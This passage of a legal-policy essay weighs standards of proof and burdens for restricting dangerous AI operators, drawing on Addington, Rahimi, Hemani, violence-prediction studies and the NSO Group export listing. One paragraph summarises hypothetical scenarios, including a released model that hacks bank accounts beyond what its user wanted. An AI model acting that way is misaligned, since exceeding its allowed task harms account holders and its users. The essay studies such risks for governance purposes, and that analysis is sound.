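# Criteria for restricting a party's control of dangerous AI capabilities

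## What has to be decided before a party is restricted

Highly autonomous AI systems are computer programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Some of them can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, which helps both attackers and defenders. A system's operator is the person, company or public body that can direct, change or stop it. Authorities in the United States and the European Union have powers to restrict operators. Restrictions range from a duty to file reports to a ban.

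An official or a judge has to decide that a particular operator is dangerous enough to restrict, even though it may not have hurt anyone yet. This decision is mostly a forecast, whereas a criminal court decides whether the accused did a certain thing. It requires evidence of a credible threat, meaning a danger supported by facts about that operator rather than one that is merely imaginable.

The usual alternative to restricting a party in advance is to sue it after the harm occurs. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company can't pay more in damages than it has, so the prospect of damages gives it too little reason to guard against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. For harms of that size, the paper recommends adding rules that apply beforehand.

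### Sources of danger and targets of restriction

"Dangerous" can refer to four different facts about an AI operation. The first is the system's capability, meaning what it can do if nothing hinders its use or its own actions. The second is the state of its safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing the system and to stop the system from acting harmfully on its own. The third and fourth are the operator's intentions and competence.

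Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three scenarios in which a model can attack computers and its developer means no harm, but something different goes wrong in each. In the first, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer wanted. In the third, a company releases a system without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm. The failures were in containment, the model's own behaviour and the safeguards, respectively. An authority could not distinguish a careless company from a careful one by proving only that its model can write worms, because a careful company's model could write them too.

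The evidence for each criterion also differs. Testers can measure capability by giving the system tasks and test its safeguards by trying to jailbreak it. Security records, staff vetting and the handling of earlier incidents show how competent a party is. Intent is harder to establish, and the evidence usually comes from contracts, customers and internal messages.

An authority also has to choose what to restrict. It can forbid a use, hold back a model, or put conditions on a party. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that US rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should apply mainly to the company.

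They object that rules on uses apply too widely. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, a small firm advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Rules on models have a different problem, which is that they become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation when responding, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding.

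Some dangers come from a company's conduct or from a combination of models, rather than from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a developer that lets a foreign power steal a powerful algorithm, one that fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, and one that quietly abolishes an internal check. They also describe a company with two models, a capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model that has such knowledge, where the danger comes from combining them. They think AI companies resemble banks more than drugmakers, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug already on the market rarely becomes riskier through something its maker does next.

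The argument is persuasive about which companies a set of rules should cover, but it does much less to show that any one company is dangerous. Its proponents suggest, as an illustration, a trigger of more than $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research and development. That threshold identifies firms worth watching, but exceeding it is not evidence that a firm is dangerous. They concede that such a trigger would miss dangerous systems once the capability spreads to firms behind the frontier. Restricting a whole company is also the least precise option, because a suspension stops its harmless products too.

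They warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if discovering one triggers regulation. The same problem arises in cases against single operators, where an authority that builds its case from a developer's own test results risks penalising the company that tested most honestly.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be of a fact before acting on it. Five of the standards in US law matter here.

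Reasonable suspicion is the weakest of these standards. It lets a police officer briefly stop someone based on specific facts that suggest a crime, but not on a hunch.

Substantial evidence is the usual test when a court reviews an agency's findings of fact. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court defined it as "more than a mere scintilla", meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support the conclusion. A federal district court in California placed it below a preponderance of the evidence in *Korngold v. Saul* (2019). The judge asks only whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's finding, not whether the finding was right.

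Preponderance of the evidence means that a claim is more likely true than not. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this as the default standard of proof in civil cases in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), an overtime pay case. The Court listed three exceptions: when a statute sets a higher standard, when the Constitution requires one, and, in rare cases, when the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual, such as removing citizenship.

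The next standard is clear and convincing evidence, which has no agreed probability attached to it. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, is the highest. It places almost the entire risk of error on society, which accepts that some guilty people will go free.

The case closest to the problem of forecasting is *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which the U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard of proof for confining a man indefinitely in a mental hospital. Frank Addington conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed two psychiatrists' testimony that he was probably dangerous. The justices thought a preponderance of the evidence was too weak a standard, because a person wrongly confined loses far more than the state does if it wrongly lets someone go. They thought the criminal standard was too strong, because it suits "specific, knowable facts" and they doubted that a state could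 ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was likely to be dangerous. So they required clear and convincing evidence.

Much of that reasoning fits an AI operator. The question is again what someone, or something, will do, and again the answer depends on experts who are often unsure. The justices took some comfort from the fact that doctors and family keep watching a patient and can get a mistake corrected, which is an argument for restrictions that come up for regular review. But the interests for which the Court has raised the standard in cases of this kind, such as liberty, citizenship and the custody of children, belong to human beings. A company that stands to lose a product has no obvious claim to the same protection. Unless a statute provides otherwise, more likely than not seems the natural starting point for findings of fact against a company. (Courts reviewing the disarming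 of individuals apply a test of their own.)

It is uncertain how much the labels for different standards of proof change real decisions. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Addington*, admitted that no directly relevant studies existed and that the effect "may well be unknowable". He kept the distinctions anyway, partly because a higher standard impresses on the decision-maker how serious the decision is.

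### Burden of proof, orders and deference

The side that carries the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and it loses if that evidence falls short. When nobody knows how dangerous something is, that side loses, so who carries the burden often matters more than the standard of proof.

A dispute over workplace exposure to benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, concerned who bears the burden of proof. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, though it had little data on the effects of such low exposures. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level until one is demonstrated, which in practice left industry to prove safety. In 1980 a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach. The plurality explained that the proponent of a rule or order ordinarily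 carries the burden, and that OSHA had not tried to meet it. Congress may shift the burden to the other side, as it has for some toxic substances, but it had not done so for OSHA.

Licensing is the most common way to shift the burden of proof. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how an approval regime for AI could follow those for drugs and aircraft, which require a company to demonstrate that a product is safe before selling it. The paper adds that if courts treat an AI model or its output as speech, the government may have to justify refusing a license. The Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech.

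An agency order or a court injunction can restrict an operator. Officials acting under a statute gather the evidence, make the findings and issue the agency order, and an operator who objects goes to court afterwards. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and whoever wants one has to persuade a judge first. Because trials are slow, plaintiffs often seek a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the judgment. As Lichtman (2007) explains in *Irreparable Benefits*, a court decides most accurately after hearing everything but most effectively before the damage becomes irreversible. A company under an agency order can also ask for an injunction against the agency, but the company must then show that it will probably win.

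Deference is a court's readiness to accept an agency's judgement without deciding the question afresh, and how much courts defer depends on the subject. They defer considerably on facts. In Social Security cases, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Biestek*, an agency's findings of fact are "conclusive" if substantial evidence supports them. Courts have largely stopped deferring on what statutes mean. Mark and Scher recount that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves what powers Congress granted.

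Courts defer to an agency's policy judgements less than to its factual findings but more than to its reading of the law. A court will strike down an agency's rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. An AI regulator could therefore expect a court to be receptive to its findings about what a model did in testing, but much less receptive to its view that its statute covers AI models.

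### Proof and risk as separate quantities

An authority's certainty about a danger is distinct from the size of the danger. In the benzene case, a U.S. Supreme Court plurality required OSHA to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that exposure posed a "significant risk". The first phrase sets the standard of proof. The second describes what OSHA had to prove, which is itself a probability and may be small. In the plurality's examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but if regularly breathing petrol vapour killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

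Under a preponderance standard, a court that is 51% sure there is a 5% chance of catastrophe can treat that 5% chance as established. Nobody has to show that the catastrophe will probably happen, so an operator may lose even if it is right that catastrophe is unlikely.

The same plurality said OSHA did not need anything near scientific certainty, or an exact figure for the risk, and could lean towards overprotection where reputable science supported its assumptions. But the justices would not accept as sufficient "the mere possibility" that some employee somewhere might face some risk of cancer.

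### A simple cost rule

The standards so far leave open how large a risk justifies a restriction. A rough answer comes from comparing the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the operator will cause a harm of size H if left alone, and let C be the cost of restricting an operator who would have been harmless. Leaving the operator alone has an expected cost of p × H. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the restriction is wasted only if the operator was harmless. Restriction pays when

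p × H > (1 − p) × C,

and rearranging gives

p > C / (C + H).

If a wrongful suspension would cost $1 billion and the feared attack would do $50 billion of damage, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the two amounts are equal, the threshold is 50%, the same as the preponderance standard, which suits an ordinary civil suit because a mistake either way is about equally bad. A threshold of 90% would fit a case where restricting the wrong party did nine times as much harm as failing to restrict the right one.

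A risk can exceed the rule's threshold without meeting the standard of proof. An authority might be 40% sure that an operator poses a 10% risk and 60% sure that it poses none. Its overall estimate of the risk is then 4%, twice the threshold in the $50 billion example. But it could not establish the 10% risk on a preponderance standard, because it does not believe that risk is more likely than not to exist.

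Posner (1986) applied similar reasoning to preliminary injunctions in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a contract dispute over surgical staplers. He wrote that a judge should grant an injunction only if the harm to the plaintiff from a wrong refusal, multiplied by the chance that refusing would be wrong, exceeds the harm to the defendant from a wrong grant, multiplied by the chance that granting would be wrong. But the chance that refusing would be wrong is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, which is different from the chance that the harm will occur. A plaintiff with a weak legal theory would therefore have a low probability in Posner's test even if the danger were enormous.

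Posner presented the formula as a summary of the factors judges already weigh: irreparable harm, the balance of harms between the parties, which party is likely to win, and the public interest. The formula did not replace those factors, and Senior District Judge Will noted in *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* that the same appeals court had soon reaffirmed the traditional test. Lichtman objects that the formula counts irreversible losses but omits irreversible gains, such as the advantage a company gains over its rivals while a court wrongly lets it continue.

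In the simple rule, H should cover only the marginal risk, the danger a system adds to what people could already do with other available tools. If attackers could do the same damage with a model that anyone can download, H may be close to zero however bad the attack. The rule also assumes that the restriction works completely, and many don't. Milder measures that prevent only some disasters can still easily meet the rule because they cost so little. A reporting duty that cost $10 million and prevented one in ten $50 billion disasters would be worth imposing once the risk of such a disaster reached about 0.2%. The benzene plurality would similarly have let OSHA require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below its limit and use the results to check whether the limit was right.

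The law, with good reason, does not rest on this calculation alone. Most obviously, H is a guess. If C is $1 billion, the threshold is about 17% when H is $5 billion and 0.2% when H is $500 billion. Experts on AI disagree about H by more than that, so the choice of H largely determines the answer. The formula also leaves out timing, while whether emergency statutes apply often depends on imminence, or how soon the harm is expected.

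The rule also adds up harms without regard to who bears them. A wrongful suspension harms one company, its staff and its customers, while everyone shares the benefit of caution. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to make a person share the risk of error equally with society when that person had much more to lose. A company has a weaker claim than a patient, but it can still fairly ask for notice, reasons and a chance to answer. Private plaintiffs who obtain a preliminary injunction must usually post a bond against the damage a mistake would cause, which was $5 million in the stapler case.

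Officials also need legal authority, because an agency that calculates a risk correctly can still lose in court if Congress never gave it the power to act. Mark and Scher describe the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. They expect the doctrine to apply to any scheme for approving AI models. The benzene plurality had a related worry that a statute letting an agency regulate any risk, however small, might be unconstitutional because it would hand over too much lawmaking power.

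## The Rahimi case and the disarming of dangerous people

The words "credible threat" appear in a federal gun law, 18 U.S.C. 922(g)(8), which makes it a crime for a person under certain domestic violence restraining orders to possess a firearm. Zackey Rahimi argued that the law violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024).

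In December 2019 Rahimi argued with his girlfriend, the mother of his child, in a car park in Texas. He dragged her to his car and shoved her in, and her head hit the dashboard. When he noticed a bystander, he reached for a gun. She ran, and he fired, though it is unclear at whom. He later phoned her and threatened to shoot her if she reported him.

She asked a state court for a restraining order, and Rahimi did not dispute her account. In February 2020 the court found that he had committed family violence, was likely to do so again, and posed a credible threat to her physical safety or the child's. He broke the order within months. Police later suspected him of at least five shootings, and when they searched his home they found a pistol, a rifle and a copy of the restraining order.

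### The majority and the dissent

Under *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the government must show that a gun restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. Judges compare why and how heavily the old and new laws restrict guns. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, found no historical law similar enough to 922(g)(8) and threw out Rahimi's conviction.

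Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, replied that the government needs a historical analogue, not a "historical twin". He found one by combining two kinds of law from the 1700s and early 1800s. Surety laws let a magistrate make a person post a bond if there was "probable ground" to suspect future misbehaviour. Anyone who refused went to jail, and anyone who posted the bond and then broke the peace lost the money. In Massachusetts the complainant needed reasonable cause to fear harm, the accused could answer the charge, and a bond could last no more than six months. "Going armed" laws punished people who had already terrified the public with dangerous weapons by imprisoning them and taking the weapons. Roberts reasoned that if the founding generation could imprison people for menacing others with guns, the lighter burden of temporarily disarming them was also permissible.

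The majority held that the government may temporarily disarm a person whom a court has found to pose a credible threat to someone else's physical safety. The holding depended on three facts. A judge had found that Rahimi himself was a threat. The statute applies only to people who had notice of the restraining order and a chance to oppose it at a hearing. The ban is also temporary, because it ends with the restraining order, which in Rahimi's case meant one or two years after his release from prison.

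The government had also argued that it could disarm Rahimi simply because he was not "responsible". Roberts rejected this argument and called the word vague. Smith (2025), in *The Third Rails of Second Amendment Jurisprudence*, concludes that such a general principle would disarm much of the population. A statute that let officials restrict any "irresponsible" AI developer would have much the same defect, even if the Constitution allowed it.

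The majority did not say how sure a judge must be that a threat is credible. Rahimi had consented to the restraining order and made no due process claim, so nobody argued the point. The justices also left open whether a person can lose his guns under an order that forbids violence but contains no finding of a threat. *Hunter v. S.F.*, a California petition listed in the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 2/23/2026* (2026), raised a related question. The petitioner had no history of violence and lost his guns under a non-violent restraining order, without a finding of a credible threat.

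Justice Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed that surety laws had the same purpose as 922(g)(8) but thought them much milder, because they amounted to a fine on bad behaviour. The laws against going armed were harsher, but they required the state to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the accused had committed a crime. Thomas objected that the majority took the purpose from the surety laws and the severity from the laws against going armed. He argued that, since prison has always existed, the government could combine laws in this way to disarm people for conduct that earlier generations had only fined.

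Thomas also objected to the procedure. The hearing concerns only the restraining order, and the gun ban follows automatically. Some states let the judge rely on hearsay. Thomas pointed out that Texas could have prosecuted Rahimi for aggravated assault, which carries up to 20 years in prison. He also warned about the word "dangerous", which English kings in the 1600s had used to justify disarming their religious and political opponents.

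Eight justices disagreed with Justice Thomas about the outcome, but his comparison is useful because it shows that magistrates could demand a bond on fairly weak evidence, while prosecutors needed very strong evidence to put someone in prison. By the same logic, an authority could require an AI operator to post a bond or carry insurance with less proof than it would need to shut the operator down.

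### How far the holding reaches

Federal agents went to see Ali Hemani in 2022 because they suspected his family of terrorism-related activities. He told them that he used marijuana about every other day, and he handed over a gun he kept at home. Prosecutors did not charge him with any terrorism-related crime. They charged him under another part of the statute at issue in Rahimi, which bans gun possession by any "unlawful user" of a controlled drug, and argued that they did not have to show that he was dangerous.

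The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Hemani in *United States v. Hemani* (June 2026), with no dissents. The government had compared him with the "habitual drunkards" of early America. Justice Gorsuch answered that the early laws on habitual drunkards covered people too drunk to manage their own affairs, mostly had little to do with violence, and usually required some proceeding before a person lost any liberty. The modern ban took effect as soon as someone became a regular user.

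Gorsuch also doubted that marijuana users were unusually dangerous as a group. The Justice Department had told prosecutors in 2013 to be lenient with them, and the government had moved some marijuana products to a less restrictive category while the case was pending. A regulator that had long tolerated a class of AI systems would similarly struggle to persuade a court that everyone who runs one is dangerous.

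The justices left open whether prosecutors could win with proof that a particular user is dangerous, or that a certain drug always makes its users dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) suggests that Congress could narrow the law along those lines. *Hemani* therefore does not require an individual finding in every case, but a government without one needs evidence about the whole group.

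Lower courts disagree most about the lifetime gun ban for people with felony convictions. According to the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Hembree* (2026), six federal appeals courts uphold the ban for all felons. In the Third and Sixth Circuits, judges examine a person's whole criminal history to decide whether that person is dangerous. The Fifth Circuit considers only the felony convictions and looks for a comparable law from the founding era. It reversed the conviction of Charles Hembree, whose only prior felony was possessing methamphetamine. The government had argued that drug possession is inherently dangerous because it enriches traffickers.

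The same kind of nonviolent record can therefore lead to opposite results. The Third Circuit (2024) sided with Bryan Range, whose crime was a false statement to obtain food stamps. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) noted that the judges called their ruling "narrow". The Second Circuit (2025) held that a man with a nonviolent financial felony had no right to an individual assessment.

The courts also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The Fifth Circuit puts a "heavy burden" on the government. The Sixth Circuit requires the defendant to show that he is not dangerous, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* of the Hostettler case.

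In a May 2026 decision, the Fifth Circuit read "credible threat" broadly. A man named Cordova had fled from the police by car, and the judges concluded that he posed a credible threat to the physical safety of others because car chases often end in catastrophe. Unlike Rahimi, who had threatened a particular woman, Cordova had endangered anyone on the road. If recklessness towards strangers is enough, the term comes much closer to covering a careless AI company.

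The U.S. Supreme Court has so far let these disagreements stand. In October 2026, it refused to hear a challenge to the gun ban for people with nonviolent felonies (Quinlan, 2026, *Justices Decline Review Of Gun Ban For Cannabis Felony*). In November, Knighton (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Really Didn't Want to Deal With Prohibited Person Cases* that the Court had declined cases about people barred from owning guns and left the existing bans in place.

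### Proof in other forecasts of danger

Judges also predict danger when they detain people before trial, commit them to mental hospitals or issue extreme-risk protection orders. More than twenty states allow these orders, often called red flag orders, which let a judge take guns from someone who has committed no crime.

| Restriction | What the judge must find | Standard of proof | How long it lasts |
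|---|---|---|---|
| Gun ban under 922(g)(8) | A credible threat to a partner or child, or an order that forbids force against them | Depends on the state | As long as the restraining order |
| Federal detention before trial | No release conditions would reasonably protect other people | Clear and convincing evidence | Until trial |
| Commitment to a mental hospital | Mental illness and a need to protect the patient or others | At least clear and convincing evidence | Possibly indefinite |
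| Extreme-risk order in Florida | Significant danger of injury to self or others from having a gun | Clear and convincing evidence | Up to 12 months, renewable |
| Extreme-risk order in Washington State | Significant danger of injury to self or others from having a gun | Preponderance of the evidence | One year, renewable |

The rule on detention comes from the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors said Anthony Salerno ran the Genovese crime family and offered evidence that he had taken part in murder conspiracies. Chief Justice Rehnquist saw detention under the Act as regulation to protect the public, not as punishment, and he stressed the Act's safeguards. It covered only people under arrest for serious crimes, and they could have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. The judge had to give written reasons,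 and an appeals court could review them immediately.

The finding in *Salerno* requires a judge to conclude both that a person is dangerous and that nothing milder than detention would work. A dangerous person can therefore still go home if supervision would be enough. A similar rule for AI would require an authority that wanted to suspend a system to explain why closer monitoring or limits on who can use it would not be enough.

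*Addington* required the same standard of proof for indefinite civil commitment. Extreme-risk orders restrict a person less, and several states require only a preponderance of the evidence. The orders also work in stages. In Florida, a judge can issue a temporary order on "reasonable cause" without hearing from the gun owner, but must hold a full hearing within 14 days. This is a sensible way to handle an emergency, because the authority can act briefly on weak evidence but must quickly find better evidence or return the guns.

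None of these laws states how probable the violence has to be.

### How accurate predictions of violence are

*The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) followed 357 patients from a psychiatric emergency department who clinicians worried would become violent, each matched with a similar patient who had raised no such concern. Over six months, 53% of the first group became violent, against 36% of the second. The clinicians' predictions were only modestly better than chance overall, and no better than chance for women.

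Structured checklists, which score a person on factors such as age and past violence, have a mixed record as well. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel, Singh, Doll and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples with nearly 25,000 people. Among people whom the tools for violence rated as likely to offend violently, a median of 41% did so, while a median of 91% of those rated as low risk did not. The tools were much better at identifying people to release than people to detain. A high-risk rating that is right 41% of the time would not on its own meet even the preponderance standard.

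These results come from groups in which violence was common. When the danger is rare, a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 operators run powerful AI systems and that 1% of them, or 100, are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous operators and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags

- 90 of the 100 dangerous operators, and
- 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

That makes 1,080 flagged operators, of whom 90, or about 8%, are dangerous. Someone told only that the test "catches 90% of dangerous operators" might easily assume that a flagged operator is 90% likely to be dangerous.

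The test is still informative, because a flag raises the probability that an operator is dangerous from 1% to 8%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.1%. But a flag alone does not make an operator more likely than not to be dangerous. For that, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.9% of harmless operators instead of 10%.

The cost rule, by contrast, would favour suspending all 1,080 operators, even though 990 of them are harmless, because the threshold was about 2% with a $50 billion attack and a $1 billion suspension. A court would be unlikely to accept that, and it would be a poor policy when a cheaper step is available. The authority could inspect the flagged operators first. If it ran a second test with the same accuracy, 81 dangerous and 99 harmless operators would fail again, so 45% of those failing would be dangerous. Among those that also failed a third test, the share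 would be about 88%.

This works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. A second evaluator who uses the same benchmark or relies on the same company documents will tend to repeat the first evaluator's errors.

A low success rate matters less when the restriction is mild and the harm is severe. *Implementation and Effectiveness of Connecticut's Risk-Based Gun Removal Law* (Swanson, Norko, Lin and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the state prevented about one suicide for every 10 to 20 times police removed someone's guns. Most of those who lost their guns would not have killed themselves, but many people would still think the removals worthwhile.

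The arithmetic also explains why a violent record is such valuable evidence. If one in five people in a group is dangerous, the same test is right about 69% of those it flags. Rahimi's attack on his girlfriend put him in a group where further violence is common, so the judge did not need an especially good test. Nobody can do the same calculation for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and none has caused the kind of catastrophe regulators fear, which leaves the share that is dangerous unknown. The example applies better to the thousands of customers who use a model than to the few companies that build one.

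### Whether autonomous weapons are "arms"

The *Rahimi* test is a constitutional minimum only where the Second Amendment applies. In *Rahimi*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the right covers, at least presumptively, "bearable arms", including kinds that did not exist in 1791. A rifle with software that helps its owner aim would probably qualify, because a person still carries and fires it. A gun on a motorised mount or a drone that picks its own targets is harder to describe as something a person bears, although a person can carry a small drone in a backpack.

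Weaver (2022), in *Everything Is Not Terminator Ai and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment*, expects autonomous weapons to reach consumers, as military technology often does. He guesses that they will include home security systems that identify threats before using force, and personal drones that protect their owners outdoors. *Does the right to bear arms cover AI guns and killer robots?* (The Next Web, 2021) describes a sentry gun that a Syrian man built in 2018, which runs from a laptop and swivels to follow heat signatures. It adds that a defensive drone could help people who cannot physically handle a gun, such as some disabled and elderly people. That is probably the best argument for treating such a drone as an arm, since the right to bear arms exists for self-defence.

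Even a weapon that a person can carry may lack protection if it is rare. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court tied the right to bear arms to weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes and accepted a tradition of restricting "dangerous and unusual weapons". In *From Muskets to Machine Guns*, a 2026 student comment, White objects that this test is circular because a government can ban a new weapon before it becomes common. A federal appeals court that upheld Maryland's assault weapons ban had the opposite worry, that a dangerous weapon could gain protection just by selling quickly before legislators reacted. Both criticisms of the test seem right to me, and both would apply to armed drones.

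White would drop the common-use test and limit only people who misuse weapons, because he reads the old English and American restrictions as rules about conduct, not types of weapon. A state would then need evidence about a person to keep armed drones from them, much as in *Rahimi*, whereas under the common-use test it could probably ban the drones outright without showing that any owner was dangerous.

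The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to decide whether people have a right to possess AR-15s and similar semiautomatic rifles, as the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/6/2026* (2026) reported. The law firm McGuireWoods expects a decision in June 2027.

The case for treating attack software as an arm is much weaker. Nobody carries it for protection in a physical confrontation, and it acts on computers, even if people are hurt as a result. A developer fighting a restriction would do better to argue that code is speech, though the law on that question is unsettled. So for most AI systems, legislators may use *Rahimi* as a model but are not required to follow it.

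### The rule against spring guns

American law already restricts one simple kind of automated weapon, the spring gun, which fires when an intruder trips a wire. After a series of break-ins, Edward and Bertha Briney rigged a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty Iowa farmhouse. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door, and the gun badly injured his leg. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a $30,000 award against the couple. Owners may not use deadly force merely to protect property, and they may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person.

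The Next Web suggests that an AI system could perhaps tell a postal worker from an intruder, which a tripwire cannot do. That would remove one objection to spring guns, but it would not have helped the Brineys, whose gun shot an actual thief. An automated gun would have to judge whether someone's life was in danger, which is much harder than recognising a burglar.

The same reasoning applies to software that automatically strikes back at a hacker. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a counterattack might disable a hospital's machines instead of the attacker's. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has no exception for self-defence. Neither that law nor the spring-gun rule depends on whether the owner is dangerous. When a device is unacceptable in anyone's hands, regulating it is simpler than predicting what its owner will do.

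### Judging a company by its record

When an authority has to forecast a company's conduct, it might use the company's past incidents as evidence, as the judge used Rahimi's assault. There is some precedent for judging companies by their records, since federal sentencing guidelines recommend heavier penalties for a company that has committed similar misconduct within the previous ten years. But those guidelines apply after a new offence, so they don't require a prediction.

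A person's habits tend to persist, whereas a company can replace its managers, its security team and its model within a year. An incident with an old model may therefore be weak evidence about the new one. It is stronger evidence if the cause tends to last, such as executives who ignored warnings. An authority would therefore need to show what caused the earlier failure and that the cause remains. A restriction based on that finding should also expire fairly soon, or end once the company fixes the problem.

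Records of past incidents are also uneven. Police and victims reported Rahimi's violence, but an AI company often discovers its own incidents and decides how much to disclose, so counting incidents would penalise companies for being candid. Deliberate concealment, or a repeat of a failure the company had promised to fix, is better evidence than the number of incidents, because a careful company is less likely to have either on its record.

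## NSO Group and the restriction of a spyware company

A company's record can also include what its customers did with its products. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, a program that governments use to spy on people through their phones. The US Commerce Department restricted NSO in 2021 because governments had used Pegasus against journalists, activists and others. A federal court restricted NSO in 2025 because it had hacked the messaging service WhatsApp.

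Pegasus is not autonomous AI, because people at NSO look for the security flaws it exploits and customers choose whom to spy on. The case is useful because it shows how much evidence an agency and a court each wanted before restricting a company over attack tools it supplied and helped to run.

Nobody disputed that NSO's tools were powerful, and the arguments were about what NSO had done with them and what it would do next. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), Tamir Gazneli, NSO's vice-president of research and development, testified in 2024 that Pegasus could secretly collect a person's location, calls and plans, and switch on the phone's microphone and camera. It could also infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything.

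### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign parties that nobody may supply with American goods, software or technology without an export licence. Under 15 CFR 744.11, *License requirements that apply to entities*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can add a party only if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

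This test is easy to meet. Its wording is close to reasonable suspicion, the standard for a police stop, and officials can act on a suspected significant risk without suspecting a past wrong. They also have a large say in what counts as a US foreign policy interest, and the regulation includes human rights anywhere in the world. A company can pose a significant risk through no fault of its own, for example because its government keeps American inspectors out.

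A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely.

In November 2021 the committee added NSO, a second Israeli spyware company called Candiru, and one firm each in Russia and Singapore that it accused of trading in hacking tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the evidence against NSO in one sentence: investigators had found that NSO and Candiru supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. The notice names no government, victim or date. It blames NSO for supplying the spyware and does not allege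 that NSO chose the targets.

NSO had no right to comment beforehand, because Congress exempted these decisions from the usual rules on public notice. The listing took effect the day the bureau published it. Since then, anyone who wants to send NSO an item covered by US export rules has needed a licence, and officials start from a presumption of refusal. The listing restricts only what NSO can buy, so it does not stop NSO from selling Pegasus.

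A listed company can ask for removal by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security may remove a company that has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. In practice, the company bears the burden of proof and has to convince every department on the committee about its future behaviour. The bureau's rule on removal requests does not entitle the company to see the evidence. The bureau's written answer is final, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the main statute on judicial review. A company that sues must therefore rely on narrower claims, such as that officials exceeded their legal powers.

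Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again* reported in June 2026 that NSO had tried to get off the list without success. In October 2025, NSO confirmed to the news site TechCrunch that American investors had bought control of the company. The bureau may not list a US person, but an Israeli company does not become a US person by having American owners. In June 2026, Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) still described NSO as listed.

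US persons are exempt from listing, so the export-control order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models had to take another form. The committee could, however, list a foreign AI developer on as little evidence as it published against NSO.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit

In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026). WhatsApp sued NSO that October.

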